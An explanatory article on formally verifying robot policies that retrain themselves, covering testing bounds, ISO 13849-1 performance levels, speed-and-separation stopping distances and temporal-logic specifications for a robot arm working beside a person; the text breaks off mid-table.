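# Formal verification and mathematical safety constraints for robots that rewrite their own policies

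## What a self-updating robot policy is and what a formal guarantee says

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In robots that learn, this function is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, joint angles and often a written instruction, and outputs motor commands. What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case that a model of the system allows, including cases nobody has tested. This is already hard for a fixed policy. Some robots also keep training on their own trials after deployment, so a proof about the original policy may not hold for the updated one.

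Researchers write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. At time step $t$ the robot receives an observation $o_t$ and the policy returns an action $a_t$. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction such as "open the drawer". The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on 96 robots that learn from pooled experience, returns a chunk of several future actions.

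Whether a robot harms someone depends not just on its policy but on the closed loop of policy, body and surroundings, each of which affects what the others do next. When an arm moves, a nearby person may or may not step back, the camera image changes, and the policy returns a new command. The same policy weights can therefore be safe on an arm with good brakes and unsafe on one with worn brakes.

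A policy update is a change to a robot's weights, or to the code around them, that outlasts the episode that produced it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, calls a change "inherited" only if it lasts in this way, so that later versions start from it. A robot that drops a cup, replans and picks it up has not updated its policy, because the adjustment ends with the episode.

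When a robot rewrites its own policy, it usually changes millions of numerical weights rather than source code. Some systems do change code. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let language-model coding agents modify the training code for a group of two-armed robots, and for one task the agents wrote the policy itself as a program. The agents had first built the safety limits, the reset routine and the success check under human guidance. The interfaces then stayed fixed, and the agents could not alter any of the three.

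### One round of learning

In self-supervised policy learning, the robot produces its own training signal. In each round, the robot acts, a component evaluates the outcome, a training job adjusts the weights, and a rule determines whether the new version replaces the old one.

*CoachSI* (2026) describes the simplest way for a robot to update its policy as training further on its successful runs. The paper's method adds a coach that works through language and never issues motor commands. With the coach, success on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. Training on the same amount of self-collected successful runs without the coach raised it only to about 52%, 7.3 points lower.

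Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, ran a fuller version, called FIND, on a real seven-joint arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer, so the end of one attempt could serve as the start of another. A vision-language model received an image of the scene and ruled out the tasks that the scene did not allow. The program then drew one of the remaining tasks at random, giving each the weight

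$$w = \max(\epsilon,\ 1 - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task and $\epsilon$ is a small floor that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. A task at 40% success therefore came up three times as often as one at 80%, provided the scene allowed both.

The system took one picture before each attempt and one after, and the vision-language model labeled the pair 1 for success or 0 for failure. The model that Fang and colleagues chose agreed with human labels on all 100 test pairs, and four other models scored between 95% and 98%. The chosen model is therefore good at detecting whether the mug hangs on the tree, but the two pictures don't show how close the gripper came to somebody's hand during the attempt. A successful attempt that nearly hit a person gets the same 1 as a safe one.

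The 1s and 0s then served as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts weights so that behaviour earns more reward. Fang and colleagues left the large pretrained model unchanged and trained a small second network that adds a bounded correction to each action. Another learned component, the critic, estimates whether the corrected action is better than the original, and the arm uses the corrected action only if the estimated benefit is large enough.

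The next step is to decide whether to keep the new version, and FIND hardly has this step. Training ran alongside practice, and the arm used the most recent weights available. The critic compares two candidate actions at one moment, rather than earlier and later versions of the policy.

The average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. Although the arm learned without human labels, a person still had to fix the scene often so that practice could continue. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, this happened 30 times, or about once every twelve minutes, usually because an object had landed in an awkward position.

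Zhou and colleagues include the missing step in their improvement procedure as a verification stage that accepts or rejects each candidate change. An independent evaluator sits outside the procedure, which can neither read nor train on the evaluator's tasks and scoring rule. They want both because the verification stage may accept a harmful change if the robot counts a failure as a success. They also separate accepting an update from releasing it. Acceptance makes the new version the starting point for later ones. Release is permission to run it on a physical robot under stated conditions, and even a restricted trial to gather evidence needs that permission. An engineer who treats acceptance as release will expose people near the robot to versions that have not been cleared to run on it.

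Systems differ in how often they update and in who judges the outcomes. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) treats deployment as a source of continual improvement for a whole fleet, whereas older practice treated it as the end of training. In *SOP* (2026), robots upload their runs while a central learner trains continuously and streams new parameters back to all of them. This leaves no obvious time to examine a candidate policy, whereas a nightly update would leave some hours. In the experiments of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots gathered the experience, but human operators reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes, so the training signal came from people.

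### Two scales of autonomy

Two recent scales are meant to measure how far a robot has moved toward rewriting its own policy. Both number their levels from zero, but the same number means different things on each.

| Level | Kolhar: how the robot gets its behaviour | Zhou and colleagues: what the robot changes, and how far the gain reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Teleoperation: a person drives it | No lasting change that the system makes on its own |
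| 1 | Imitation of recorded demonstrations | Changes what it uses to do the task; gain on the same task |
| 2 | Supervised real-time learning | Also changes its improvement procedure; gain on the same task |
| 3 | Self-supervised learning | Changes what it uses to do the task; gain across tasks |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning | Also changes its improvement procedure; gain across tasks |
| 5 | (none) | As level 4, and each revised procedure demonstrably improves the robot more than the one before |

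One engineer, Kolhar (2026), proposed the five-level scale in *We know how to build smarter robots*. He tests humanoid robots at Figure AI and writes in his own name. The scale sorts robots by how they process information and generate behaviour. At Level 2, the robot notices that it is unsure, pauses, asks a person for a correction and learns from it. At Level 3, it labels its own successes and failures, and the tester faces a system that is "continuously rewriting its own policy". He thinks formal methods become necessary at this level. At Level 4, the robot treats every task as an optimisation problem and may find solutions that no human could have demonstrated.

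The Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation do not apply here. They depend on how attentive the human must be, where the car may operate and who takes over when it fails. Kolhar first set out his scale in *Standardizing Robot Control Levels* (2026), which departs from those levels on the ground that they leave out the control algorithm and the move from fixed training data to learning in real time. The L0–L5 scale does not measure driver attention either.

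Levels 3 and 4 of the five-level scale are hard to distinguish in practice because "self-supervised" describes where the training signal comes from, while "reinforcement learning" describes how training uses it. A robot can combine the two, as FIND does when it labels its own attempts from pictures and feeds the labels to a reinforcement learner. Which level it gets matters little to a safety assessor, since in both cases the robot learns from its own trials and its policy changes.

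Zhou and colleagues use different criteria. One is whether an update changes the parts the robot uses during a task, as fine-tuning the grasping network does, or the procedure that produces and selects updates, which includes the curriculum, the learning rule and the standard for accepting a candidate. Another is whether the gain carries over to other tasks. They define a task by the sequence of skills it needs, so taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different one because the robot must also open the door. L5 requires an outside evaluator to confirm the gain under matched conditions, and the survey found no published system that has met this requirement.

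L0 includes workflows whose lasting changes depend on people labelling or intervening during the learning. By this rule, the 96-robot fleet with its human labellers counts as L0, even though its weights keep changing. FIND is presumably L1, unless its thirty rescues count as people intervening. A low level on this scale is therefore no evidence that the policy now running is the one somebody tested, so that evidence has to come from the update log.

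### The arm and the person

For example, suppose a robot arm works beside a person at a shared bench. The arm is moving at speed $v$ straight towards the person, across a gap $g$. The controller needs 0.1 s to react to sensor readings, and the arm keeps its speed during that time. It then brakes at 2 m/s². The person may be walking towards the arm at up to 1.6 m/s.

The arm works all day and records its attempts. At night, a training job labels the attempts, adjusts the weights and produces a new version for the morning. This makes the arm Level 3 on Kolhar's scale. It is also L1 on Zhou and colleagues' scale if it gets better at its one task without human labels.

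Retraining does not change the brakes or how fast people walk, but it can change how large a $v$ the policy commands at a given $g$. If slow handovers time out and count as failures, the next version may well approach faster, and the success labels would not penalize that.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee about this arm consists of a specification, a model with its assumptions, and a proof.

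The specification is a requirement precise enough that any behaviour either meets it or does not. "The arm must not hurt anyone" is too vague. "The arm must stop before the gap between it and a person reaches zero" comes closer, if it also defines what counts as stopped and which points on the arm and the person the gap is measured between.

The model describes what can happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical version, a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which state can follow which under each action, a set $I$ of initial states, and labels that give the elementary facts true in each state. A behaviour is a sequence of states. For the arm, a state contains at least $g$ and $v$, and the relation has to allow every movement of the person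 up to 1.6 m/s. The reaction time, the braking rate and the walking speed are assumptions of the model. The guarantee does not cover somebody who runs at the arm at 3 m/s, because the model does not include that speed.

The proof connects the two. In the notation of Manganaris and colleagues, with $\varphi$ for the specification and $\tau$ for a trajectory (the course that the closed loop takes over time), it establishes that

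$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I \text{ and every } \tau \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce in the model from } s_0:\quad \tau \models \varphi,$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that the trajectory satisfies the specification. The weight rests on the word "every". If the model has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can explore all possible executions, and it either confirms the property or returns a trace that violates it. Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so for the arm the usual approach is to compute a set that encloses every state the closed loop can reach, and to show that this set contains no unsafe state.

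The guarantee is a statement about the policy $\pi$, and retraining replaces $\pi$ with a different function. The original theorem is still true, but it describes a controller that the robot no longer runs. If the proof depended on the old weights, we don't know whether the new policy satisfies $\varphi$ until someone proves it again.

A test supports a much weaker claim than a proof. It runs the closed loop from some initial states and records what happens. A thousand approaches without a violation show that the specification held on those trajectories, but they don't prove that it holds for a gap and speed nobody tried. However, because tests use the real arm and its real brakes, they may expose a wrong assumption that a proof would miss.

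Engineers can also use falsification, which means searching for a single initial state from which the closed loop violates $\varphi$. Manganaris and colleagues point out that it differs from verification by only one negation but is much easier, since the search need not be exhaustive and needs fewer assumptions about the network or the environment. For the arm, an optimiser could vary the starting gap, the starting speed and the person's path to look for the runs with the smallest clearance. One collision in the simulator shows that the policy fails there. Finding no collision doesn't show that none is possible, because the search may have been poor.

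A runtime monitor checks the robot's current run against the requirement and can halt the policy when something goes wrong. The hard limits in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues include such a check, which ends the attempt as a failure and starts the reset if the robot leaves its permitted region. Monitors suit large policies because they need to follow only the current run, but for the same reason they prove nothing in advance. An alarm at the moment of contact is too late to help the person at the bench, so the monitor has to predict contact early enough to leave the arm its 0.1 s and its braking time. Some monitors read features from inside the policy network. Zhou and colleagues warn that retraining can change both those features and the situations the robot gets into, so that the monitor needs recalibrating on data from the new version.

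## Deciding when testing is not enough

Kolhar argues that formal methods become "genuinely necessary rather than optional" once a robot rewrites its own policy through self-supervised learning. He says engineers must then state the safety constraints on the learning process mathematically and verify them, because tests alone no longer suffice. He offers this as a test engineer's judgement, without a calculation. A short calculation supports his claim about testing. A robot that retrains every night never runs one policy long enough to show a low failure rate. But the policy itself may not need a proof, since another part of the closed loop may be able to prevent the harm.

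### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that every trial of a policy has the same probability $p$ of a dangerous failure and that the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all go well is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of $p$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

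$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the zero-failure rule, after 1,000 approaches to the person at the bench without a collision, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. An arm that makes 1,000 approaches a day could therefore still have about three collisions a day. Similarly, after $T$ failure-free hours, the upper bound is about $3/T$ failures per hour.

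Suppose the arm's owner wants fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that the arm meets this target takes 3 million failure-free hours. One arm working 20 hours a day would need about 410 years. A fleet of 1,000 arms with identical weights would run a combined 20,000 hours a day and need 150 days.

One failure per million hours is also a boundary in ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The standard sorts these parts into five performance levels, from a (least reliable) to e, by how often they fail dangerously. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, lists the limits in its guide to the standard. The last two columns below apply the zero-failure rule to these limits.

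| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 150 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 1,500 |

These limits come from the 2015 edition. The 2023 edition renamed the quantity without technical change, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). The limits apply to parts that perform a safety function, such as stopping a drive when somebody opens a guard door. Engineers normally estimate the failure rate of such parts from component data and the circuit's structure, and they must also guard against design and software errors. So the table shows how much testing a learned policy would need if it had to perform the safety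 function alone.

Testing would take longer in practice. A policy whose true failure rate is half the limit for level d has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure, so most such policies would fail the test. After one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The rule also assumes that test conditions match later use and that somebody notices every dangerous failure. A success label that records only whether the mug ended up on its tree would miss most dangerous failures.

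### What a nightly update does to the count

The classic paper on this problem, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concerns ordinary software that does not change. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below one in 10 million hours ultrareliable, and conclude that testing cannot establish them.

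The arm's target of one failure per million hours isn't in that region. Butler and Finelli would call it moderate reliability, and a company with 1,000 robots and half a year could in principle test for it, so their argument doesn't settle whether testing is enough for the arm. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the levels one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest", which still allows some claims.

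Nightly retraining removes that room. Over the 150 days the fleet would run 150 different policies, each for one day. A clean day of 20,000 hours gives an upper bound of one failure in about 6,700 hours, which is 150 times the target. Doubling the fleet halves this bound but also doubles the hours that people spend next to the robots the next day. Whatever the size of the fleet, one clean day is therefore consistent with an average of up to three dangerous failures the next day, even if the policy stays the same.

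Tonight's policy is mostly the same as last night's, so an engineer might want to count the test hours from earlier policies. Software engineers have tried something similar with reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from the failures of its earlier versions. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By the model's estimate, reaching one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would have taken 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

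Even that extrapolation depends on repairs lowering the failure rate in a regular way. There is much less reason to expect this of retraining, because it changes many weights at once and may improve handovers while making the arm brake later. Zhou and colleagues report simulations by Coursey and colleagues (2026) in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, so a policy can apparently still perform its old tasks but do them less safely.

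There may be enough computing power to simulate the missing hours, since 3,000 simulated arms running at 100 times real speed would complete 3 million hours in a ten-hour night. But the resulting bound would apply only to failures in the simulator, where people's behavior is simulated too. In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues had three coding agents write controllers that push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

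Risk also adds up over successive versions. If $V_k$ is a safety violation in round $k$ and its probability is at most $\delta_k$, Zhou and colleagues give the bound

$$P(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_K) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K,$$

which holds even if the rounds are not independent. An arm that met the target every day would have a daily risk of at most 20 in a million, and a yearly risk of at most 0.73%. To use the sum, the owner needs a valid $\delta_k$ for each of the 365 versions. Yesterday's estimate won't do, unless there is a reason why it still applies to today's policy.

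### Trying out the policy is part of the hazard

The zero-failure rule treats a failed trial as data, but a failed trial at the bench may break someone's hand. Suppose an update gives the fleet a true rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. On average, the first failure would come after half a day. The company would then know to reject that version, but only because someone had been injured.

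Zhou and colleagues point out that a policy that is safe after training can still cause harm while gathering the experience it trains on. They also count the risk from rejected trials, recovery movements and resets. A rule that keeps only good versions does not reduce this risk, because a bad version still moves the arm while someone tests it.

Learning makes the conflict sharper, because the arm has to approach faster at least a few times to discover whether doing so produces more successful handovers. Kolhar thinks the hardest part of validating such a robot is agreeing, before testing begins, on what "safe exploration" means for that machine. For the arm, the team would have to decide whether a fast approach that stops two centimetres from a hand is an acceptable experiment.

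The company can run the first trials in an empty cell, or with a padded dummy on the other side of the bench. These trials protect people, and skipping them would be reckless. But a dummy doesn't reach for the same cup as the arm or step the wrong way when startled, so hours without an accident in the cell show only how the robot behaves there. Someone still has to be the first person to work beside the new version.

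### What self-improving robots do now

The fullest published example is ENPIRE, in which coding agents rewrite the training code of two-armed robots. Xiao and colleagues ran it at eight stations, with tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block, putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card and cutting a zip tie. They report 99% success on tasks including the block, the pins and the zip tie, but they counted an episode as a success even if the robot needed several of its eight permitted retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on fewer than half of them could reach the same figure. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure partly to reward recovery from mistakes. That is reasonable for inserting pins, but when a person is in the robot's way, the first attempt matters.

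The agents work fast. Eight robots with eight agents reached near-perfect pin insertion in about 40 minutes, while one robot with one agent took more than an hour and a half. Nobody approved the agents' individual commands, and the agents had unrestricted internet access. People did their work beforehand, supplying a few minutes of examples of success and failure and assessing the reset and checking routines.

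Fixed limits on the arms' workspace and motion protect the hardware, along with an automatic reset when an arm breaks them and a cap on each gripper's force. With the cap, a bad contact ends in a stall instead of a damaging push. Xiao and colleagues describe the cap mainly as protection for the gripper, the parts and the fixtures while the robots run unattended. They report tests but no proof that the arms stay within the limits or that the limits would keep a person safe.

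Their stopping target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. By the zero-failure rule, 50 straight successes put the failure rate below about 6%. That bound is too optimistic here because the agents kept trying new versions. A policy that fails one episode in twenty has about an 8% chance of 50 successes in a row, so a team that tests enough such policies will eventually see one pass. Zhou and colleagues call for error control across rounds, and for fresh evidence when earlier test results have influenced what the robot learned.

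In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that learns from experience. Xiao and colleagues group it with methods that still depend on people to collect data, reset scenes for evaluation and adjust the algorithm. People also had to keep resetting the FIND arm's scene.

Zhou and colleagues found that most results in the field cover single safety components. They found limited evidence about safety when a robot's improvement procedure itself changes and later versions inherit the change. So current practice shows that self-improving robots can learn to handle pins without proofs, but not that they can do without proofs near people.

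### The case against proving the policy

An engineer can accept all of the arithmetic and still choose not to prove anything about the policy. The simplest way is to build a robot that cannot do much harm. If the arm is light and slow and its motors cannot press hard, even the worst policy can cause only bruises. These limits hold for the current policy and every later one, as long as they are built into the motors or into a controller that training cannot change.

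ISO 13849-1 allows this reasoning. An engineer derives the performance level that a safety function needs from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. IFA works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, where the operator's hands are constantly near a fast blade, and arrives at level e. People are also frequently exposed to the bench arm. If the arm can break bones, its safety function needs level d when the person has a fair chance of avoiding the harm, and level e otherwise. If the arm can cause only slight injuries that heal, the safety function needs level b or c.

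The argument has to cover the tool as well as the arm. In one of the ENPIRE tasks the gripper holds scissors, and a blade may injure someone at a force that would be harmless through a rubber pad. A policy that learns to pick up new objects can therefore change how severe an injury would be, even if the motors stay the same.

For stronger robots, the usual alternative is a fixed protective layer, such as a safety filter that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces dangerous ones. Machine builders already divide controls this way. IFA separates the parts that carry out safety functions from the rest of the control system, which is usually far larger and handles normal operation. In a learning robot, the policy would belong to this larger part, so engineers could verify the small protective layer once, even if the policy changed every night.

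I think this argument defeats the broad reading of Kolhar's claim, that every new network needs its own proof. But it works only if the layer and the policy don't fail together. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 separately written versions of one program a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An arm whose policy and safety filter share one camera has the same weakness, because neither can detect a person the camera misses.

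The policy also affects how often the layer has to act. Suppose the filter lets through one dangerous command in a million. If the policy issues one dangerous command per hour, the arm has one dangerous failure per million hours. If retraining raises that to ten commands per hour, the failure rate is ten times higher, even though the filter is unchanged. Zhou and colleagues want logs to record proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

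A narrower version of Kolhar's claim holds. If a failure could seriously injure someone and the policy changes faster than anyone can test it, some part of the closed loop, not necessarily the network, needs a guarantee that still holds after each update. His Level 3 is also a poor threshold for requiring such a guarantee. Test results for a fleet that retrains every night on labels from human operators go out of date just as quickly, while a self-supervised robot that pushes foam blocks and updates once a year may need no proof.

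### A rule for deciding

It is safer to consider the relevant factors in order, starting with severity, than to score them and multiply the scores. Kolhar criticises a common method of risk analysis for multiplying scores. The method rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, so a catastrophic failure (10 × 1 × 1) can get the same score of 10 as a trivial one (1 × 1 × 10).

1. Assume that the policy commands the worst movement that the hardware and the fixed limits permit. If the result is at most a slight injury that heals, limits and ordinary tests are enough, however often the policy changes.
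2. If the injury could be serious, check whether a fixed layer prevents it for every command the policy might issue. Training must not be able to alter the layer, and the layer needs its own way of detecting people. If it meets these conditions, prove the layer and monitor how often it intervenes.
3. If there is no such layer, divide 3 by the acceptable failure rate per hour and compare the result with the hours that one version will run. If testing can supply those hours without endangering anyone, it may suffice. Otherwise the engineers need a proof that covers each new version before its release, or they have to update less often.
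4. Consider what a rollback can undo. If a bad version only drops cups, the team can detect the problem and restore the old weights. Restoring them won't heal a hand or, as Zhou and colleagues point out, repair a mechanical fault, so for such harms the evidence has to exist before the first movement.

The assessment should use the maximum speed that the fixed limits allow, not the speeds recorded in past logs. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* describes the 2023 edition's method for judging whether a person can avoid the harm, in which high speed alone is enough to rate avoidance "scarcely possible". An update that makes the arm approach faster could therefore raise the required level from d to e. IFA explains that a good accident history on comparable machines can lower the required level by one step, but a history collected under an earlier policy is weak evidence of how a robot will behave after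 it has learned a new one.

Under the rule, testing alone is fairly clearly not enough to release the bench arm. The arm can seriously injure someone, people are near it all day, and each version works for 20 hours when the target calls for 3 million. The owner needs either a fixed layer proven to stop the arm in time, or a proof for each new policy before the morning shift.

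## Turning a hazard into a mathematical constraint

Before anyone can prove that the bench arm meets a safety requirement, an engineer has to write the requirement as a formula. The engineer names the harm, chooses quantities the robot can measure, and writes a formula over them. The engineer then checks that some controller can satisfy the formula and that a robot that satisfies it cannot cause the harm. If either check fails, the engineer returns to an earlier step, which happens with both checks for the bench arm.

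### From a harm to a stopping distance

Suppose the harm is that the moving arm hits the person. No controller can satisfy the requirement "never touch the person", because the person can walk into the arm while it stands still. The requirement can instead be "be stationary before contact", which a controller with working brakes can achieve. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same idea and counts a fully stopped arm as "invariably safe", whatever the person does next.

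Some robots, such as humanoids, fall over when power to their motors is cut, and may land on a person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines the safe state as standing still in balance. An engineer who writes "be stationary" as a constraint for a humanoid has to check that its balance controller can reach that state from any posture the policy may reach, which is much harder than checking the brakes of a bench-mounted arm.

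For the arm, the measurable quantities are the gap $g$ and the speed $v$, and the requirement is that $v = 0$ whenever $g = 0$. A controller can't wait for that moment, so the engineer works backwards to the gap at which the arm has to start stopping. During the 0.1 s reaction time the arm travels $0.1v$. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes $v/2$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/4$. The person may walk towards the arm at 1.6 m/s during the whole stop. The three distances add up to

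$$S(v) = 1.6\left(0.1 + \frac{v}{2}\right) + 0.1v + \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

At 1 m/s the distance is 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.31 m, and the person's walking accounts for nearly three quarters of it. Brakes twice as strong would cut the distance to 0.79 m, mainly because the person would have less time to walk.

Solving $g = S(v)$ for $v$ turns the distance into a speed limit:

$$v_{\max}(g) = \sqrt{4g + 2.6} - 1.8.$$

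*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the separation rule in this form. The bench arm may move at 0.77 m/s when the gap is 1 m and must be stationary when the gap is 16 cm.

No controller can guarantee the natural first draft of the formula, "always $g \ge S(v)$", for the same reason that none can guarantee "never touch the person". Since $S(0)$ is 0.16 m, a person who walks up to a stopped arm and stands 10 cm away violates the formula even though the arm is not moving. Even a perfect emergency stop violates it briefly, because the gap keeps shrinking during the reaction time while the arm's speed, and so $S(v)$, stays the same.

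The repaired version requires the controller to command braking whenever the measured gap is below $S(v)$. If the arm starts the shift at rest and follows this rule, it is stationary before any contact. When the gap equals $S(v)$, the arm is at most 0.1 s from braking, and from that moment until it stops, the arm and person together can cover at most $S(v)$. The argument assumes that the 0.1 s includes the wait for the next sensor reading. It also assumes that $v$ is the highest speed the arm can reach before the brakes act; otherwise, a policy that is still accelerating will overshoot.

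The last step is to check that the rule excludes the harm. The arm's elbow may be closer to the person than its gripper is, so checking one gap isn't enough. Thumm and colleagues check every link of the robot against every body part. The rule also doesn't protect someone who walks into a stationary pair of scissors, a different harm that needs its own formula.

The rule may also be too strict. An arm that has to stop 16 cm short cannot place a cup in someone's hand. For such tasks, Thumm and colleagues use a requirement that permits contact. At every moment, either contact must be impossible or the arm's kinetic energy must be below the injury threshold for the body part it could touch. The threshold depends on whether the arm can clamp the person against something. They cite experiments in which a body part that was free to move could safely take up to 20 times the contact force of a clamped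 one. The final draft of the robot standard has a simpler rule that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues warn against this rule because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

### The same distance in the robot standards

The industrial robot standards contain this calculation under the name "speed and separation monitoring". Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the minimum distance as

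$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first three terms are the same as in $S(v)$: the person's movement, the robot's movement before it reacts, and its braking distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the person's movement as above, multiplying 1.6 m/s by the sum of the reaction and stopping times. The other terms account for imperfect sensing. $C$ is how far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

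The formula first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that it is now in a binding annex of the main standard, ISO 10218-2:2025.

Bricher and Müller set the walking speed in the formula to 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 m/s when they are closer, as the specification prescribes when a person's speed isn't measured. The higher walking speed lowers the bench arm's permitted speed at half a metre from 0.34 to 0.26 m/s.

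Errors in the inputs can easily change the required distance by more than the sensing terms do. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a commercial arm moving at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. The result is 0.236 m before adding the terms for sensing the person. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, so the stopping time and distance are inconsistent. Using 25 cm increases the result to 0.436 m.

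Bricher and Müller measured how well neural networks locate people in images from a depth camera. With the best method, the error in depth stayed below 15 cm for people within 4 m. Adding 15 cm for $Z_d$ raises the bench arm's distance at 1 m/s from 1.31 to 1.46 m. But their error bound is the mean error plus one standard deviation, which about one reading in six exceeds if errors are normally distributed. In some poses the system did not detect the person, and no value of $Z_d$ can compensate for that. Camera systems are also slow, and every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds another 26 cm to the bench arm's distance at 1 m/s.

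### Writing rules about time

Engineers use temporal logic to express "whenever" and "before", because ordinary algebra can't describe how events follow each other. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "the brake is on". It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and adds operators for time.

| Operator | True at a given step if | Example for the arm |
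|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step | stop button pressed ⇒ X brake on |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G (contact ⇒ stationary) |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F cup delivered |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that | stationary U reset |

A missing pair of brackets can change what a formula means. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter a conference room while it is busy, written as G busy ⇒ ¬inside. By the usual convention, G applies only to what directly follows it, so this formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not inside it now. A robot could satisfy the formula and still walk in on any meeting that eventually ends. The intended rule is G (busy ⇒ ¬inside).

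The "until" operator, U, can also misstate a requirement. Suppose the arm has to stay still after an emergency stop until somebody resets it. The formula "stationary U reset" also requires the reset to happen, so an arm that correctly stays still but is never reset violates it. The engineer has to add "or always stationary".

LTL has no clock and no numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals, so that $F_{[0,\,0.6]}$ means "at some point in the next 0.6 seconds". An arm with a top speed of 1 m/s needs at most 0.6 s to react and stop, so an engineer might write

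$$G\,\big(g < S(v) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.6]}\; v = 0\big).$$

The arm can satisfy this, but the formula doesn't exclude the harm. At 0.2 m/s, $S(v)$ is 0.35 m, and a walking person closes that gap in about 0.2 s. The arm could hit them while still moving, stop 0.4 s later and satisfy the formula. The braking rule is better because it says when braking must start:

$$G\,\big(g < S(v) \Rightarrow \text{brake}\big).$$

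Papers also define the operators differently. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) define "φ until ψ between 2 and 5 seconds" to require that φ hold from now on. As written in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), φ need only hold from second 2, so if φ is "stationary", the arm may move for the first two seconds. Anyone who reuses a formula should check which definition their verifier implements.

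### Measuring how close a run came to a violation

STL also has a numerical measure, called robustness, of how well a recorded run satisfies a formula. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the run violates it. For a comparison such as $g \ge S(v)$, robustness is the difference $g - S(v)$. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum, as *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) sets out.

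Suppose the log of one approach contains three samples, and an engineer scores them against the stricter draft rule, "always $g \ge S(v)$".

| Gap $g$ | Speed $v$ | $S(v)$ | Margin $g - S(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
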